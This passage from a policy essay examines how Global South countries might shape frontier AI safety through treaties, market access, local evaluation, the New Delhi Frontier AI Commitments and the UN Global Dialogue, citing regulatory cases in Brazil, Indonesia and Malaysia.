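The same advocates argue that few people work on AI policy in these countries, so each person can make a large difference. This is plausible, because a ministry writing its first AI strategy might consult ten people, while thousands of lobbyists compete for attention in Washington. However, an adviser could rewrite Ghana's strategy without changing what a company in San Francisco builds.

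### Votes and legitimacy in treaties

Countries without frontier developers form a large majority at the United Nations and can use their votes to create institutions. For example, 117 countries voted for the members of the UN's scientific panel. A treaty on AI would also be more legitimate if most of the world had helped to write it.

Encode, a youth organisation with national branches, made this argument before the Paris summit of February 2025. Podar, Baffour and colleagues, in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, warn that countries may dismiss rules written without them as Western-centric or neo-colonial, and then not comply. Eight people signed the report's call to action, from India, Ghana, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Bangladesh, Lebanon, Uzbekistan and Kenya. Two of the three other authors belong to the American branch. They set five objectives:

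1. Help countries of the Global South set up AI safety institutes.
2. Coordinate a global moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons.
3. Use AI responsibly to meet the UN's development goals.
4. Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
5. Reduce language and cultural bias in AI systems.

Their example of a treaty that lacked legitimacy is the 2018 Global Compact for Migration. It fits their argument badly, because the compact's trouble was that powerful countries pulled out, including the United States, Australia and several members of the European Union. An AI treaty backed by the whole Global South could have the same trouble. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*).

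Their example of toxic waste is better. In the 1980s and 1990s, rich countries shipped hazardous waste to poorer ones with weak environmental laws, until the Basel Convention restricted the trade. The United States has never ratified the convention, but American exporters are still limited by it because member countries normally may not trade hazardous waste with non-members. An AI treaty could similarly forbid members to buy from developers that refuse independent tests. This would work only if the developers wanted those customers.

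Encode's plan relies much more on persuasion. Podar and colleagues address their recommendations to governments of the Global North and leave what Southern governments should do for a later report. They call for a feasibility study for new safety institutes within six months and the first groundwork within two years. They also want development agencies such as USAID to have AI projects audited before deployment. The US government closed USAID that July, which shows how quickly a plan that depends on another country's government can fail. The ASEAN AI Safety Network, by contrast, came from Southeast Asian governments themselves.

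### Market access

A country can also make safety a condition of doing business there. When melamine got into Chinese milk powder in 2008 and harmed some 300,000 children, 24 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America banned the products, according to Podar and colleagues. They use the case to show how weak rules in one country endanger others, but it also shows that importing countries can act against a producer they don't regulate. AI is harder to stop at the border than milk powder, because people can use a foreign chatbot online or download an open model.

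Whether a developer accepts the condition depends on what the market is worth. Suppose that it would cost a developer $3 million a year to meet a country's safety rules, and that it makes $1 million a year there. The developer would probably leave. If ten such countries adopted the same rules, and each added $200,000 for tests in its own languages, the sums would be:

profit: 10 × $1 million = $10 million

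cost: $3 million + (10 × $200,000) = $5 million

The developer would now do better to comply. But each of the ten countries would be tempted to offer weaker rules in return for a data centre. Podar and colleagues use the term "regulatory arbitrage" for a developer moving to wherever the rules burden it least.

India has much more bargaining power than most of these countries. Fortune reported that it had become Anthropic's second-largest market by the time of the New Delhi summit. But its agreements with the United States suggest that it would not readily shut out an American developer. On the day the Network opened, India joined the American-led Pax Silica alliance. The two governments also announced a partnership in which both pledged rules that put growth ahead of restriction, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory from Consensus to Capability* (2026). This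 is the consultancy's summary rather than the wording of the agreement.

Dependence can also give the supplier leverage over the country. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, said in New Delhi that every government and hospital needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button" of its AI. He has an interest in the argument because he sells an alternative to American models, but a health ministry locked into one chatbot supplier can hardly threaten to leave. Open models can make that threat more credible because the ministry could run one itself.

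### Evidence from use

People who use a system in an unfamiliar setting may find faults that its developer missed. Podar and colleagues give the example of M-PESA, Kenya's mobile money service, which lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of the country's total, out of poverty. It also brought new kinds of fraud, opaque prices and a concentration of power in a few companies. Kenyan officials dealt with these problems early, so officials elsewhere could learn from their experience.

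For AI, the evidence must reach somebody who can change the model. One direct route is to work with the developer. The Asia Group reports that Anthropic plans to develop locally relevant evaluations with three Indian organisations, including Karya, which belongs to the Network. A fault that Karya finds in such a project should reach Anthropic's engineers, whereas one described in a published report might not. But Anthropic can decide which results to act on, and Karya may not want to embarrass a partner.

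This is also the only one of the four routes that needs no power over the developer, since an engineer may fix a fault simply because it is bad for users. The route is therefore most promising for faults that are easy to fix, such as a misunderstood expression in Chichewa, and least promising where improving safety would lose the company customers or delay a release.

### The sceptical case

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that frontier AI comes almost entirely from the United States and "a little bit" from China. Other countries therefore have no way to force a global conversation, and the two powers don't really need their input. A developer has to obey the government where its staff and data centres are, but it can ignore a small foreign government or stop serving that country's citizens.

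Events in September 2026 support him. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Four days later, Trump signed an accord at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Both arrangements deal with how frontier developers behave, and no country without such developers was party to either.

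However, the accord that left out the rest of the world is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, so in that respect it is no better than what India obtained in February. France, Japan and Germany were not parties either, which suggests that the important division is between the two AI powers and everyone else, as Philip Thigo said in New Delhi. An outside auditor could also be useful to other countries. It could test a model's safeguards in Hausa as easily as in English, if someone asked it to and paid Hausa speakers.

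If Leicht is right that nearly all decisions about frontier models come from Washington and Beijing, a donor who cares only about catastrophic risk might do more good by paying for advocates there. This argument is strong when applied to a foundation that can spend its money anywhere, but weaker when applied to a Kenyan lawyer, who knows Kenya's courts and would have little chance of influencing Congress. She is mostly choosing between AI policy and other work in Nairobi.

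### The New Delhi commitments

These arguments can be tested against the public record if three kinds of success are kept separate. A country may attend a meeting, get its concerns into a text, or get a developer to do something differently, and only the third makes a model safer.

The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are the best opportunity so far to see all three, because companies joined them directly. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced them on 19 February 2026. He spoke of two commitments but then outlined four areas, with some repetition, according to Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. The other accounts agree on two:

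- **Usage data.** Companies will study how people really use AI and publish anonymised, aggregated findings by the next summit. The ministry wants evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", in words that Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reproduces.
- **Multilingual evaluation.** Companies will improve how they test models across languages, cultures and kinds of use, especially in the Global South.

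The usage data is mainly about economics, but it could help with safety. Suppose forty people report dangerous answers from a health chatbot in Swahili. The failure rate is at least 1% if the chatbot has answered 4,000 questions in Swahili, but could be as low as 0.001% if it has answered four million. Only the company knows the total. To be useful here, the data would have to be broken down by language and subject, and the published descriptions of the commitment mention no such breakdown.

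The second commitment leaves companies free to choose their tools and methods, as Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* reported. A company could therefore translate an English test into Hindi and count that as progress. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that this would be inadequate, because a translated Western health test may barely cover tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West.

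#### Did all the model makers join?

No published list of signatories to the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments supports the claim that every maker of frontier models signed. The longest list, from The Asia Group, names seven foreign companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere) and four Indian developers (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* leaves out Amazon and Cohere. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names the four Indian developers and refers to the rest only as "global frontier AI firms".

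None of these lists includes xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. The lists may be incomplete, but an absence of Chinese developers would fit Perrigo's report that China was "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. Several Chinese companies were approached about a set of safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and one, Zhipu, signed, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Any such gap matters because Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, led the Samiksha test of Indian languages.

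#### What has followed?

The deadline for the usage data is the Swiss summit in June 2027, so it is too early to say that anyone has broken the promise. The Asia Group says companies are expected to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, which came out of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies. Companies would therefore use a system designed by rich countries to report on a promise they made in the Global South and largely about it.

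It will also be hard to tell whether the promise made a difference, because each company could keep it by continuing what it was already doing. OpenAI had published its IndQA benchmark in November 2025, three months before the summit, and Anthropic had been publishing data on how people use Claude since early 2025. Results for languages a company had not tested before would be evidence of a change, as would a release it delayed because a model did badly in Bengali.

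Companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. When researchers scored them on eight commitments to the White House, using public evidence up to the end of 2024, OpenAI got 83% and Apple 13%. To make the New Delhi promise easier to check, Bhatia and colleagues ask companies to publish detailed results regularly, tell the communities that helped with a test what the company changed, and stop threatening independent researchers with legal action. They also object to access schemes in which a company picks its own evaluators.

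The commitments are still evidence that the Global South can change the wording of an agreement. Languages other than English had little place in the companies' earlier joint promises, but one of the two made in New Delhi covers them. Bhatia and colleagues call this multilingual pledge the first of its kind and credit years of work by language researchers and civil society. As advocates, they may overrate advocacy, and India's government surely deserves much of the credit for negotiating the text.

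This may have drawn attention away from safety. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) notes that safety was not a core theme of the summit. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, complained that people discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but that none of this reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more hopeful, seeing it as a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and wanted them to lead to binding agreements.

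### The Global Dialogue

At the opening of the Global Dialogue on 6 July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres said it gave "every country a seat at the table", according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, or 84% of the UN's 193 members, along with more than 60 ministers and 3,000 participants. The co-chairs had earlier given lower figures of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Both country counts are far above the thirty or so at Bletchley Park. The United States, however, took little or no part in the Dialogue.

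More than half of the written suggestions sent before the meeting came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026). Urvashi Aneja launched the Network, and she and Gupta both work at Digital Futures Lab, so this assessment comes from people who had made requests of the Dialogue.

#### What people asked for and what they got

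The official outcome is a summary by the co-chairs, not a treaty. They saw "emerging convergence" in four areas, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

1. AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not just access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
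3. Human rights, and children's protection in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and existing initiatives need to fit together better.

In its submission, the Network had asked for independent evaluation capacity in addition to the industry's own reporting. The second of the four areas covers technical and institutional capacity in general, which a country could build by training people to install chatbots. None of the four areas requires independent testing of those chatbots.

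The Network had also asked for explicit attention to the concentration of power. The fourth area makes a related but much weaker point, that no company can govern AI alone. It does not say that a few companies have too much power over it. According to Aneja and Gupta, the scientific panel's report and some side sessions addressed the subject more directly, but neither the report nor the Dialogue said clearly who was responsible for the harms.

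The South Centre's complaint about too many overlapping forums got a better response. The co-chairs want more "coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives", but the map of forums that Danish had requested would be more useful than another appeal for coherence.

The emphasis on computing power and skills probably reflects what many Southern governments want. Aneja and Gupta object to it because it assumes that more access to AI is always good, and they ask which companies and investors gain when a "brittle and risky technology" spreads. A text can't easily satisfy both sides, so a minister from a poor country might consider the summary a success while a campaigner from the same country considers it a failure.

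It is also hard to show that any submission caused any particular sentence, because the co-chairs might have written about divides in computing power anyway. UN documents have long discussed the digital divide. On 8 July, the day after the Dialogue, civil society groups met at the Palais des Nations for a programme that drew 180 people, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). The Network organised at least one of the sessions. Participants repeatedly called for more transparency about how organisers shape the Dialogue's agenda and inputs. A simple remedy would be to publish a list of the requests with the co-chairs' reply to each. American regulators already have to answer the significant comments they receive on a proposed rule.

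#### From words to obligations

Before the meeting, co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador said tangible outcomes were an aim, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Aneja and Gupta doubt that the Dialogue can deliver them in its present form, because the UN has no authority to turn the discussion into binding commitments for companies. They also note that researchers and communities had documented many of the harms well before Geneva. Domestic surveillance and AI in war hardly came up at the meeting.

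They want the next session, in New York in May 2027, to separate questions that still need discussion from harms that researchers have already documented. For the documented harms, they propose mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines. Kratsios's refusal is an obstacle to this, because a binding text would need the consent of the states where the developers are, and the United States did not fully join even a discussion.

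Another of their proposals avoids this difficulty. The Dialogue could give governments and civil society practical tools, such as procurement standards, model disclosure rules and ways to report incidents. A ministry in Nepal, for example, could write a UN standard into its next contract without US permission. They also suggest regular regional meetings with their own budgets, where participants could shape the agenda instead of only submitting comments. Both proposals require funding but not a treaty.

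### Have developers changed what they do?

So far, there is no public evidence that a developer has changed a model because of the New Delhi commitments, the Global Dialogue or the Network. All three are recent, and a company may have changed a model without announcing it.

National regulators have done better. In July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI. Meta switched off some of its generative AI features in the country and negotiated. By the end of August it had agreed to notify users and make it easier for them to object, and the authority let the training resume. Brazil has no frontier developer, but it has over 200 million people, most of whom use Meta's apps. The dispute was about privacy, though, rather than a model's capabilities.

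In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people were using it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Within days the social network X, where Grok runs, announced restrictions on such images, and both countries later restored access. It is unclear how much the blocks influenced X's decision, since British and Californian authorities were also investigating. Still, both governments acted early, and they did so by using their control over access rather than by taking part in a summit.

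Both cases had features that a small country may struggle to reproduce. The regulators had legal powers, the companies wanted the local users, and people could see the harm without special access to the model. These features would not help a regulator in Malawi who suspected that a model could assist with a biological weapon. She would need specialists to test the suspicion and some reason for the developer to listen, and the developer could lose the whole Malawian market with little effect on its business.
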